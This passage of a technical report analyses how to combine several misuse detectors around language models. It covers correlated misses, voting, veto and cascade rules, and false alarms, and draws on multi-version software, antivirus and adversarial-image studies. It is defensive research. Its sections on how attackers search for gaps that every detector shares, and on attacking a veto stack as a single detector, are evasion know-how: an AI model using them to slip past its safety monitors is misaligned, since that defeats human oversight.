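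With more than two detectors, the correlation between pairs is no longer enough to work out the joint miss rate. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together, and a second invented population shows why. In this one, 1 case in 101 is very hard, with θ = 0.9, and the other 100 have θ = 0.092. The average miss rate is again 10%, and the correlation between any two detectors is again 0.07. Yet larger portfolios perform very differently:

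| Joint miss rate | Two detectors | Three detectors | Nine detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 1% | 0.1% | 0.0000001% |
| Half the cases moderately hard | 1.64% | 0.29% | 0.00001% |
| 1 case in 101 very hard | 1.64% | 0.80% | 0.38% |

In the last row, going from three detectors to nine only halves the joint miss rate, because almost all the remaining misses come from the small group of very hard cases. Testing detectors in pairs would not reveal the difference between the last two rows, so an operator with a large portfolio needs to count the cases that every detector misses.

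*SAGE* (2026), a proposal for layered safeguards around generative AI, describes a similar limit. It assumes that a common cause, such as shared training data or infrastructure, degrades all the layers at once with probability at most γ, and that their misses are otherwise independent. The joint miss rate is then at most γ plus the product of the individual miss rates. If γ is 0.5% and five detectors each miss 10% of cases, this bound is 0.501%, and adding more detectors can't lower it below 0.5%. The true rate could be lower, because some detectors might still work when the common cause occurs, but the developer would need other evidence to claim that.

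### Detectors that find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every program came from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods, for instance in different programming languages or with different kinds of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ<sub>A</sub> or θ<sub>B</sub>. If an operator takes one detector from each population, the joint miss rate is:

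E[θ<sub>A</sub>θ<sub>B</sub>] = E[θ<sub>A</sub>]E[θ<sub>B</sub>] + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

Unlike a variance, this covariance can be negative. In the earlier example, method A has a 0.02 chance of missing each case in one half of the cases and a 0.18 chance in the other half. If method B has these chances reversed, each detector still misses 10% of cases overall, but both miss the same case only 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.36% of the time. That rate would be 1% if their misses were independent and 1.64% for two detectors of the same kind.

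It would be unwise to count on a negative covariance. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, saw no way to justify assuming one in a real application. Some cases are probably hard for every method. But using different methods can help even when the covariance is positive. The average of (θ<sub>A</sub> − θ<sub>B</sub>)² can't be negative, and expanding it shows that E[θ<sub>A</sub>θ<sub>B</sub>] is never more than the average of E[θ<sub>A</sub>²] and E[θ<sub>B</sub>²]. So the miss rate of a mixed pair is never higher than the average of the miss rates of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. If those two pairs are equally good, the mixed pair is at least as good as either.

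Mixing methods can hurt if one is much weaker. Suppose method B produces detectors that miss 60% of the cases that are easy for A and 20% of those that are hard for A. The two methods complement each other, since the covariance is negative, but the mixed pair misses 2.4% of cases, while two detectors built separately by method A miss 1.64%. B's detectors miss so many cases overall that their different pattern of misses doesn't make up for it, so a low correlation alone is not enough reason to add a detector.

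These formulas describe averages over hypothetical populations of detectors. A particular pair may do better or worse than the average for its kind, and the only way to find out is to test it. The formulas are more useful for deciding which pairs are worth testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the second model to intrusion detectors, which look for attacks on computer networks. They thought that designers of these systems had a better chance than programmers of finding complementary pairs, because they can see which clues each detector uses and so which attacks it is likely to miss. Nobody can know θ for every possible attack, so they proposed measuring miss rates by type of attack. Here is how that might look for a likelihood filter and a guard model, with invented figures:

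| Attack type | Share of attacks | Filter misses | Guard model misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish endings | 50% | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |
| Fluent role-play | 50% | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| All attacks | 100% | 50% | 20% | 5.5% |

The table's 5.5% is lower than the 10% from multiplying the overall miss rates because each detector is strongest where the other is weakest. The last column still assumes that misses are independent within each type, which holds if, say, all the role-play attacks are equally hard for one of the detectors. Littlewood and Strigini also give an upper limit that doesn't need this assumption. Within each type, the pair can't miss more than its better member does, so here it misses at most 5% of the first type and 10% of the second, or 7.5% overall. An operator can calculate this limit from separate tests of the two detectors if the tests report results by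 type.

### Comparing pairs and counting effective detectors

φ is harder to interpret when the two miss rates differ, because it then can't reach 1. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two detectors miss exactly the same prompts, and in that case their miss rates would be equal. If one misses 5% and the other 20%, the most they can jointly miss is 5%, which happens when the second detector misses everything that the first does. Putting that joint miss rate into the formula gives the highest possible correlation, where p₁ is the smaller miss rate:

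φ<sub>max</sub> = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

For miss rates of 5% and 20%, the maximum φ is 0.46. At that value, the weaker detector catches none of the cases the stronger one misses. But if two detectors with the same φ each miss 10%, the second catches almost half of what the first misses. Yang therefore reports both φ and its share of the maximum.

Another approach is to estimate how many independent detectors a portfolio is equivalent to. Two measures of this are in use, and they quantify different things.

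Kish's effective sample size comes from survey statistics. If k sources of error are equally variable and have an average correlation of φ̄, averaging them reduces the variance only as much as averaging this many independent ones would:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for the effective number of independent judges to nine language models that voted on how pairs of sentences are related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the effective number was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. As the number of judges grows, the formula approaches 1 / 0.391, so even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

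Kish's formula suits panels that average or vote. A stack in which any single flag blocks a prompt fails only when every detector misses, and for this Yang proposes a measure called multiplication-equivalent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the miss rates, which for two detectors is √(p₁p₂). The formula gives the number of independent detectors, each with miss rate g, that would have the same joint miss rate. For two detectors that each miss 10% of cases and both miss 4.9%, this number is ln(0.049) / ln(0.1), or about 1.31. It would be 2 if their misses were independent.

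The minimum value is ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(g), because the joint miss rate can't exceed the smallest individual one. This equals 1 only when the miss rates are equal. For detectors that miss 5% and 20%, g is again 10%, so the minimum is ln(0.05) / ln(0.1), or 1.30. At that value, the weaker detector catches nothing that the stronger one misses, whereas in the pair with equal miss rates, a value of 1.3 means the second detector is useful. Yang reports the minimum next to each figure, along with a version of the figure rescaled to run from 0 at the minimum to 1 for independent misses.

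The choice of measure matters, as the two populations in the earlier table show. For nine detectors, Kish's formula gives 5.7 in both populations because it depends only on the average correlation. The number of equivalent layers is 7.0 when half the cases are moderately hard but only 2.4 when 1 case in 101 is very hard because, unlike Kish's formula, it reflects the small group of cases that nearly every detector misses.

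Neither count measures accuracy. Two poor detectors with unrelated misses score 2, while two excellent ones that share their few misses score close to 1 and may still let through far fewer attacks. If a test finds no joint misses, it gives only a lower limit for Yang's measure, and that limit depends on how many cases the test included. An operator choosing between stacks should look first at the joint miss rate and use the counts to judge whether the detectors' misses overlap.

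### What changes when someone is searching for the gap

All of these figures are averages over a mix of cases, and the attacker chooses the mix. In the example with the likelihood filter and the guard model, the pair misses 5.5% of attacks when the two types of attack are equally common. An attacker who stops using gibberish endings raises that to 9.5% without needing a new kind of attack.

The effect is much larger when the joint misses are concentrated. Nine detectors from the population with 1 very hard case in 101 jointly miss 0.38% of cases, so an attacker trying cases at random would need about 260 attempts, on average, to get one past them all. But a very hard case gets past all nine with probability 0.9⁹, or 39%. If the attacker can work out what made the first success different and write more prompts like it, about 39% of those will succeed, even though the joint miss rate on the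 original test set is still 0.38%.

It also matters whether an attacker can reuse a gap. Suppose one stack misses 1% of test prompts, scattered among unrelated requests, and each miss depends on accidents of wording. A second stack misses only 0.1%, but all the prompts it misses use the same obscure cipher, which can disguise any request and which the protected model understands. The second stack's miss rate is ten times lower on the test set, but it does far worse against an attacker who has found the cipher, because nearly every request will get through. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about network security, where intruders who discover a hole may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it.

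This can change which detector is worth adding. For the second stack, a detector that recognises the cipher would lower the average miss rate by just 0.1 percentage points, but it would block the one method that works for every request. A detector that removed 90% of the first stack's scattered misses would have nine times the marginal contribution on the test set, but it might make little difference to someone who can keep rewording a prompt until it passes.

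A portfolio can still make the attacker's search harder. A prompt has to get past every detector at once, and a change that evades one may trigger another. For example, a disguise that gets past a guard model may make the text strange enough for a likelihood filter to flag. But the joint miss rate on fixed cases doesn't measure this difficulty. If two stacks each miss 1% of a benchmark, one might take an attacker ten attempts to defeat and the other ten thousand. Littlewood and Strigini suggest measuring the time until the first successful intrusion, which does depend on how hard the search is. Yang's figures come from fixed cases, and he warns that a stack that protects almost as well as two independent layers on those cases may not do so against an attack aimed at what both layers miss.

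## Theory: rules for combining verdicts and their false alarms

In most of the calculations so far, one flag is enough to block a prompt. An operator can also take a vote, require agreement, add up scores, or use one detector's verdict to decide whether to run another. With the same detectors, these rules produce very different numbers of misses and false alarms.

### The veto rule

Under a veto rule, one flag is enough to block a prompt, so a harmless prompt has to get past every detector. If seven detectors each independently flag 1% of harmless prompts, 0.99<sup>7</sup>, or 93.2%, get past all seven, and the stack blocks the other 6.8%.

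Holding the total false-alarm rate at 1% limits each of the seven detectors to flagging 1 − 0.99<sup>1/7</sup>, or about 0.14%, of harmless prompts. That takes stricter thresholds, which cause more misses. Suppose a detector's scores for harmless prompts follow a bell curve, and its scores for harmful prompts follow the same curve shifted upwards. If it misses 40% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, it misses 66% at 0.14%. Seven such detectors with independent misses would jointly miss 0.16% of harmful prompts at the original thresholds and 5.2% at the stricter ones. That is still much better than one detector's 40%, but it is 32 times the miss rate calculated without limiting total false alarms.

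Real detectors can lose even more when their false-alarm budget is cut. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that read a model's internal signals in *Beyond AUROC*. On Llama-2, one of them, MTK, caught an average of 57% of prompts across twelve jailbreak families with a 5% false-alarm budget, but only 12.5% with a 1% budget. For one family, its detection rate rose from 11% to 100% as the measured false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A small cut in a detector's share of the budget can therefore remove nearly all its coverage of one kind of attack.

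The detectors don't need equal shares of the false-alarm budget. In the same tests, a likelihood filter with a 1% budget caught every prompt from a family of suffix attacks on three of the four protected models, while the internal detectors caught almost none. The filter caught an average of only 12% to 17% of prompts across all the attack families on those models, but giving it part of the budget could still be worthwhile.

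### Why most flags can be wrong

The rarer harmful requests are, the more false alarms outnumber correct flags. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful and the stack catches all of them:

| Total false-alarm rate | False alarms per million requests | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 6.8% | about 68,000 | 0.15% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 50% |

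Better detection can't do much about this. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a computer network where 2 in every 100,000 events are intrusions. If a system detects every intrusion and raises a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless events, 66% of its alarms are correct. If it detects only 70% of intrusions, with the same false alarm rate, 58% are correct. If it detects every intrusion but raises a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 harmless events, only 17% are correct.

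How much false alarms matter depends on what a flag triggers. Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring a system whose alarms were mostly false. If a flag only sends a prompt to another automatic check, a 1% share of correct flags may be acceptable. If it blocks the user, the operator refuses 99 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops.

### Agreement and majority votes

Unlike a veto, requiring every detector to agree reduces false alarms but misses more harmful prompts. Under this rule, two independent detectors that each miss 10% of harmful prompts and flag 1% of harmless ones would together miss 19% of harmful prompts and flag only 0.01% of harmless ones. A majority vote has error rates between those of the two rules, as *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) shows for medical tests. With three such detectors,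 a majority vote misses 2.8% of harmful prompts and flags 0.03% of harmless ones, both lower than the rates for a single detector.

In the invented comparison below, the operator adjusts the thresholds so that every rule flags 1% of harmless prompts. The scores are independent and, as before, follow bell curves. Each of the three generalists can recognise any attack, though not very well. Each of the three specialists recognises one of three equally common types of attack and gives the other two types the same scores as harmless prompts.

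| Rule | Misses with three generalists | Misses with three specialists |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 40% | 68% |
| Veto | 17% | 10% |
| Majority vote | 6% | 89% |
| Unanimous agreement | 11% | 95% |
| Sum of the three scores | 2% | 51% |

The veto is the worst of these rules for the generalists. Many attacks get three moderately high scores, which together are strong evidence of harm, but a veto ignores any score below the threshold. For the specialists, the veto is the best rule by a wide margin, because in a vote the two detectors that can't recognise an attack outnumber the one that can. Real portfolios fall between these extremes, but one whose detectors cover different attacks is closer to the right-hand column.

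### Overlapping misses and overlapping false alarms

A veto catches fewer attacks when the detectors' misses are correlated, but it blocks fewer harmless prompts when their false alarms are correlated. If two detectors each flag 1% of harmless prompts, a veto blocks 2% if they never flag the same prompt, 1.99% if their false alarms are independent, and 1% if they flag exactly the same prompts. At a correlation of 0.5 it blocks 1.5%, which leaves room for looser thresholds.

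Detectors that can each veto a prompt therefore work best together when they miss different attacks but flag the same harmless prompts. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) note in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that the reverse holds when both tests must be positive. Overlapping misses then do less damage, because an attack that one detector misses gets through whether or not the other catches it, and false alarms should overlap as little as possible.

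Two guard models trained on the same data could easily overlap on both harmful and harmless prompts, so it may be difficult to get one kind of overlap without the other. If the two models are identical, giving the second a veto adds no false alarms but catches nothing new. An operator has to measure the overlap separately on harmful and harmless prompts, and then test the assembled stack, because safeguards that alter a prompt or response can together cause refusals that none of them causes alone. The stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% expected from separate tests of its members.

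### Cascades

In a cascade, a detector that uses little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to one that uses more. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to Viola and Jones's 2001 system for detecting objects in images, in which a low-compute layer quickly rejected the vast majority of negative examples.

When both stages must flag a prompt before the operator blocks it, the cascade is simply the agreement rule run in sequence. It gives the same verdicts as running both detectors on everything, as Böttcher and colleagues point out, but needs fewer tests. Suppose the first stage misses 5% of harmful prompts and flags 10% of harmless ones, while the second misses 10% and flags 1%, and their errors are independent:

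| Arrangement | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Second stage alone | 10% | 1% |
| Cascade | 14.5% | 0.1% |
| Veto | 0.5% | 10.9% |

The cascade misses more harmful prompts than its second stage would alone, because the second stage checks only what the first one flags. It catches only the prompts that both detectors flag, so the pair's union coverage is not a useful measure of what it catches. In return, the operator runs the expensive detector on only about 10% of traffic and refuses far fewer harmless requests.

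The first stage can have a low threshold because a flag there only leads to another check. In an experimental cascade described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic set the first stage to flag the vast majority of its red-team examples. That stage passed about 10% of traffic to a second classifier that used three times as much compute as the first. By those figures, the cascade used about 43% as much compute as running the larger classifier on everything. Anthropic's later production cascade passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

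A second stage can greatly increase the share of flags that are correct. In an example from *Agentic Security* (2026), 5% of inputs are positive, and the first stage catches 90% of them and flags 30% of the rest. Adding a judge that catches 85% of the positives it receives and flags 10% of the negatives raises the share of correct flags from 14% to 57%, though the share of positives caught falls to 76.5%. The improvement disappears if the judge repeats the first stage's mistakes. But a judge that misses different attacks doesn't help either, so a pair that works well under a veto may do badly as a cascade.

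An operator could instead send the second stage everything that the first stage *clears*. This would preserve the union coverage but save almost no computation, because nearly all traffic is harmless and a first stage that flags 1% would pass on about 99%.

Another arrangement, which Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini, sends the second stage only the cases where the first stage is uncertain. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), running a fine-tuned Llama model on the 40% of cases where a probe was least certain worked as well as running it on all of them. The probe's confident verdicts stood, so the second model still could not correct the probe's confident misses.

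### Routers

A router chooses one detector for each input, so only the router and that detector run, and false alarms don't add up across detectors. Each of the three specialists in the earlier example could therefore run at a 1% false-alarm rate, where it catches 95% of its own type of attack. If the router chose correctly 80% of the time, the system would miss about 24% of attacks, compared with 10% under the veto. The router would need to choose correctly about 95% of the time to match the veto.

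Consulting several detectors is one way to hedge against a router's bad choices. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes BAGEL, a system that adds randomly chosen detectors to the router's choice and averages their scores.

### Weighting evidence by likelihood ratio

No simple rule is best for every portfolio, but there is a general way to find the best rule when the operator knows how often each pattern of verdicts occurs. A pattern's likelihood ratio is its frequency among harmful prompts divided by its frequency among harmless ones. Here is an invented example with two detectors:

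| Verdicts | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 30% | 0.1% | 300 |
| Only A flags | 45% | 0.5% | 90 |
| Only B flags | 10% | 1.4% | 7 |
| Neither flags | 15% | 98% | 0.15 |

The operator should block the patterns with the highest ratios until the false-alarm budget runs out. Blocking the top two catches 75% of harmful prompts and flags 0.6% of harmless ones. Blocking the third as well turns the rule into a veto, which catches 85% but flags 2%. The veto would exceed a budget of 1%, but the operator could block the top two patterns and use the remaining 0.4% by blocking a random 29% of the prompts that only B flags.

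By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, no other rule based on the same verdicts catches more harmful prompts for the same number of false alarms. If a rule blocks prompts with a low ratio while allowing some with a higher one, the operator can block higher-ratio prompts in place of lower-ratio ones, keeping the number of harmless prompts blocked the same, and this always catches more harmful prompts.

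Barreno, Cardenas and Tygar (2007) applied the lemma to combinations of classifiers in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*. They proved that the veto and unanimous agreement are each optimal for some limit on false alarms if the verdicts are independent and the thresholds fixed, but neither is guaranteed to be optimal if the verdicts are correlated. In one of their examples, a flag from the second classifier makes the positive class *less* likely whatever the first one's verdict, even though the second classifier is better than chance on its own. A vote that gives every flag a positive weight can't implement the best rule in that case.

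The frequencies are hard to estimate. Seven detectors have 128 possible patterns of verdicts, and 20 have more than a million, most of which will never occur in a test set. If the operator assumes the verdicts are independent, they can multiply the likelihood ratios of the separate verdicts, which is the same as adding their logarithms. Engineers call this weighted vote the Chair–Varshney rule, and *IR-UWB Detection and Fusion Strategies using Multiple Detector Types* (2015) applies it to detectors of radio pulses.

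For example, suppose a strong detector catches 90% of attacks and a weak one catches 40%, each with 1% false alarms. A flag from the strong detector adds ln(0.90/0.01) = 4.5 to the total, and a flag from the weak one adds 3.7. If the strong detector doesn't flag an input, the total falls by 2.3, but if the weak one doesn't, it falls by only 0.5, because the weak detector misses most attacks anyway. An unweighted majority vote would count the two detectors equally.

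Scores contain more information than verdicts, and a trained combination can use it. Logistic regression, for example, learns a weight for each detector's score from labelled prompts, and can avoid counting two near-duplicate detectors as separate evidence. For the three generalists, the likelihood-ratio rule is exactly the sum of the scores. Using this sum cut misses to 2%, from 17% with the veto. For the specialists, the likelihood-ratio rule is close to a veto, because one very high score is enough to flag a prompt. No weighted sum can reproduce that rule, so the operator would need a more flexible model than logistic regression.

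In Anthropic's tests, a weighted average of a probe's score and a small classifier's score stopped more jailbreaks than either alone at the same refusal rate. Anthropic chose the weights on the test set, which biases the result upward, but equal weights did nearly as well. Averaging two external classifiers helped less, and their scores were more strongly correlated. This fits Tumer and Ghosh's analysis in *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification*, where averaging N unbiased classifiers can divide the error they add by N if their individual errors are uncorrelated.

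### When the traffic or the attacks change

The Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees the best rule only for the mix of prompts that produced the frequencies. If harmless traffic changes, the rule can exceed its false-alarm budget. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of a curated collection of instructions, but it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the protected model. Resetting the threshold on real prompts fixed most of this, but average detection on Llama-2 fell from 96.5% to 57%. Such errors compound under a veto, where any one detector can block a prompt. If seven independent detectors each flag 3% of harmless real traffic where the operator expected 1%, together they block 19% of harmless prompts.

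Changes in the attacks can make the learned weights wrong. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 collections of prompts and measured how often they scored a malicious prompt above a harmless one. The figure was 99.6% when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, but 91.2% when Fomin held out each collection in turn for testing. Many of the features the probes relied on identified a particular collection, and their weights shrank or changed sign when that collection was missing from training. A combination trained on detectors' scores could go wrong in the same way, so holding out whole collections is a better test of it than a random split.

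Formal guarantees have the same weakness. *Conf-Guard* (2026) adds a statistical guarantee to existing classifiers. It was quite robust when calibrated on only 10 of 13 attack strategies, but the guarantee sometimes failed.

A veto is less sensitive to changes in the attacks than a trained combination, because its operator can set the thresholds using harmless traffic alone. If one detector gives a new attack a very high score, the veto blocks it, even if that detector was nearly useless on older attacks. A trained combination may give that detector almost no weight and so miss the attack. Adding scores also lets an adaptive attacker cancel out a high score from one detector by pushing another's score far down. An operator can limit both problems by reserving part of the false-alarm budget, say 0.2 percentage points of the 1%, for blocking any prompt that a single detector scores extremely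 high.

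## Earlier measurements: multi-version software, antivirus engines and image classifiers

Engineers were measuring how often separately built systems fail together long before anyone put detectors around a language model. The most relevant experiments involve multi-version software, antivirus engines and image classifiers. They are dated as evidence about AI, because the software and antivirus studies did not test AI systems and the image classifiers were small neural networks from around 2017 to 2020. The source of their test cases still matters. The software engineers generated inputs at random, the antivirus researchers collected malware that was already spreading, and the image researchers built attacks against the exact combination they were testing.

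### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978 and was used mostly in safety-critical systems because it was expensive, but people are trying it again now that language models write programs cheaply. Some systems instead ran two versions and switched to a safe state if they disagreed. On Swedish railways, for example, the signals turned red.

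Advocates of multi-version programming assumed that separately written versions of a program would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18, all from one specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the acceptance test would not filter the same faults out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

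The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, compared with fewer than one expected under independence.

Pairs of versions differed widely in ways these totals don't show. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and one California version also failed on all of them. Another California version failed on 260 inputs, but never on the same input as any Virginia version. The first California version would have been useless as a backup for the Virginia program, while the second would have covered every failure. Both came from the same university and were written to the same specification, so an engineer could have learned which was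 the better backup only by testing them.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Some were mathematical misconceptions. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when precision is limited. But this mistake made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times. Many of the faults that did cause simultaneous failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. Checking the designs for common mistakes would therefore have been a poor way to predict which versions would fail together.

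This fits Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which some inputs are harder than others. The programmers worked separately, so copying is an unlikely explanation, and the experiment comes close to isolating the effect of common difficulty. But Knight and Leveson also suggested that ordinary testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. Guard models could have the same problem if their developers all test on the same public benchmarks.

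Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the student programmers had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. In a later UCLA experiment, six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of them was identical.

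Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They argued that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different faults can cause failures on the same input, and they found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested whether failures were independent. They added that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for diversity than their own specification did. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led replication that collected 20 programs from four universities using methods close to UCLA's, also rejected independence.

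Redundancy still greatly reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's data. The average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the average majority vote of three versions failed on 0.004%, a reduction of about 94%. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about 0.0001%, so a safety case that assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of nearly 40.

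Later reviews focused less on whether independence holds and more on measuring shared failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite the 2001 review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini for the conclusion that the reliability of a redundant system depends on coincident failures, not on how reliable its parts are. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that aircraft need, because joint failures would be too rare to observe. Detector developers face a milder version of this problem. To show with 95% confidence that a stack misses fewer than 1 in 100,000 attacks, they would need to test it on about 300,000 representative attacks with no misses.

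### Antivirus engines on collected malware

Antivirus software is the closest precedent for misuse detection. Many companies sell detectors for the same threat, and an operator can quarantine a file if any one of them flags it. The main studies, by overlapping groups of researchers, collected malware with honeypots (decoy computers that invite attack) and sent each sample every day to VirusTotal, which scans files with dozens of engines. *Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) used samples from 2008, and *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?* (Cukier, Gashi and colleagues, 2013) used samples from 2012. Both studies excluded engines that missed more than 10% of cases, so that very poor products would not exaggerate the benefit of adding another engine.

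| | 2008 samples | 2012 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Malware samples | 1,599 | 922 |
| Engines tested | 32 | 42 |
| Engines kept for the combinations | 26 | 35 |
| Single engines that caught everything | none | none |
| Pairs that caught everything | 25% | under 12% |
| Groups of three that caught everything | 52% | under 24% |
| Most engines to miss one sample on the same day | 14 | 31 |

*Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2012), a fuller analysis of the 2008 samples, found that the average pair of engines missed about a tenth as much as the average single engine. But an operator can buy the best engine instead of an average one. The first study of those samples, *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues, 2009), found that only 163 of the 496 possible pairs of the 32 engines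 (33%) did better than the best single engine, which missed 0.027% of cases.

Combining weak engines with each other barely helped. The six weak engines each missed between 23% and 98% of cases, and 14 of their 15 possible pairs still missed at least 11%, while the other missed 9%. Combinations that included strong engines did much better. Of the 91 pairs made from the 14 strongest engines, 46 caught everything, as did 11 of the 84 pairs that joined a weak engine to a strong one. In those 11 pairs, the weak engine caught every case the strong one missed.

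By 2012, three of the best antivirus engines each missed only one case out of roughly 20,000, counting each sample on each day as a case, so adding a second engine to any of them could have caught at most one more.

Comparison with the best engine slightly understates a portfolio's value, though, because buyers don't know in advance which engine will be best. Engines also sometimes got worse. One tested in 2008 stopped detecting 586 samples it had previously caught, and some of the ten best engines had smaller lapses. A second engine can cover these gaps. It can also shorten the wait for protection against new malware, since the operator needs only the faster of two vendors to add a signature (a pattern that identifies a piece of malware). Guard models also change with updates, so a portfolio may help more over a year than it appears to in a single test.

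Some samples evaded almost every engine. When Bishop and colleagues narrowed the 2008 comparison to the ten best engines, most samples were easy to detect, but the hardest still escaped at least half of the checks. In the 2012 data, an operator would have needed 32 engines to be sure of catching every sample, regardless of which engines they chose.

None of these studies measured false alarms, because every file they tested was malware. This is a serious gap because adding engines under a veto rule can only improve the results on malware. The finding that any 15 engines caught every 2008 sample therefore doesn't show that anyone should run 15 engines. The researchers tried voting to limit false alarms. Requiring two flags instead of one cut the share of three-engine groups that caught every 2008 sample from 52% to under 5%. Voting did better on the 2012 samples, where more than a third of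 the possible 27-engine panels caught everything by majority vote.

Gashi and colleagues suggest that vendors may have caused some of the lapses in detection by deleting signatures that also flagged clean files. If so, a second engine that still caught the malware may have been using a signature that the first vendor had good reason to drop, and some of the apparent gain from combining the engines may come with extra false alarms.

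The samples were also less varied than a collection of that size might be. In the 2008 collection, 1,054 of the 1,599 samples appeared only once, but these belonged to just 81 families and probably came from malware that rewrites itself each time it spreads. VirusTotal also shares samples with the vendors, which helps the engines improve but may make them more alike. The studies tested only each product's signature matching, not its monitoring of how programs behave. The percentages are therefore rough, but in both years a second engine often caught what the first one missed, and a few samples got past most of the engines.

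### Image classifiers under direct attack

The people who wrote that malware could not adapt it to the pairs of engines that researchers later combined. Work on image classifiers removed this limitation. An adversarial example is an image altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked whether several weak defences against such images combine into a strong one. Their attacker knew everything about the defended system, including its parameters, and used an optimiser to search for a small alteration that would get past the defences.

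They attacked three combinations. The first, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer colours and on a smoothed copy, and flags the image if the results differ too much. Its designers paired these two methods because reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few. The second combination used a general classifier and a set of specialists, each trained on a subset of the possible labels, and treated disagreement among them as a warning sign. The third joined three detectors that different researchers had developed separately, and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. One detector examined the image and the other two examined the classifier's internal activations, so this combination resembled a guard model used with probes.

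All three combinations failed. The table gives the average size of the alteration that the attack used, where a larger number means a more visible change:

| Combination | Images | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | Small colour photographs | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Generalist and specialists | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | not given | 2.50 |
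| Three separate detectors | Small colour photographs | 0.11 | not given | 0.18 |

In most rows the combination forced the attacker to make a larger change, but He and colleagues judged the changes still very small. The search doesn't always find the smallest possible change, so the second row doesn't prove that feature squeezing was weaker than one of its parts, but it is no evidence that the combination was stronger.

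Stacking the three detectors helped so little because an attacker could attack them as one. When any detector can veto an image, the image gets through only if the highest of the three scores stays below the threshold. He and colleagues therefore treated that highest score as the output of a single detector and ran their usual attack against it. The same approach works on any stack whose combined score an attacker can calculate.

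He and colleagues suspected that the attacker's job was easier because images that fool one detector often fool others. Their measurements support this only in part. Images built to fool either of two of the detectors also fooled the third at least 92% of the time, but images built to fool the third fooled each of the other two only about 20% of the time. On that fixed set of images, adding either of the other two detectors to the third would have appeared to stop about 80% of successful attacks. The attacker still fooled all three together by including them all in the search for adversarial images.

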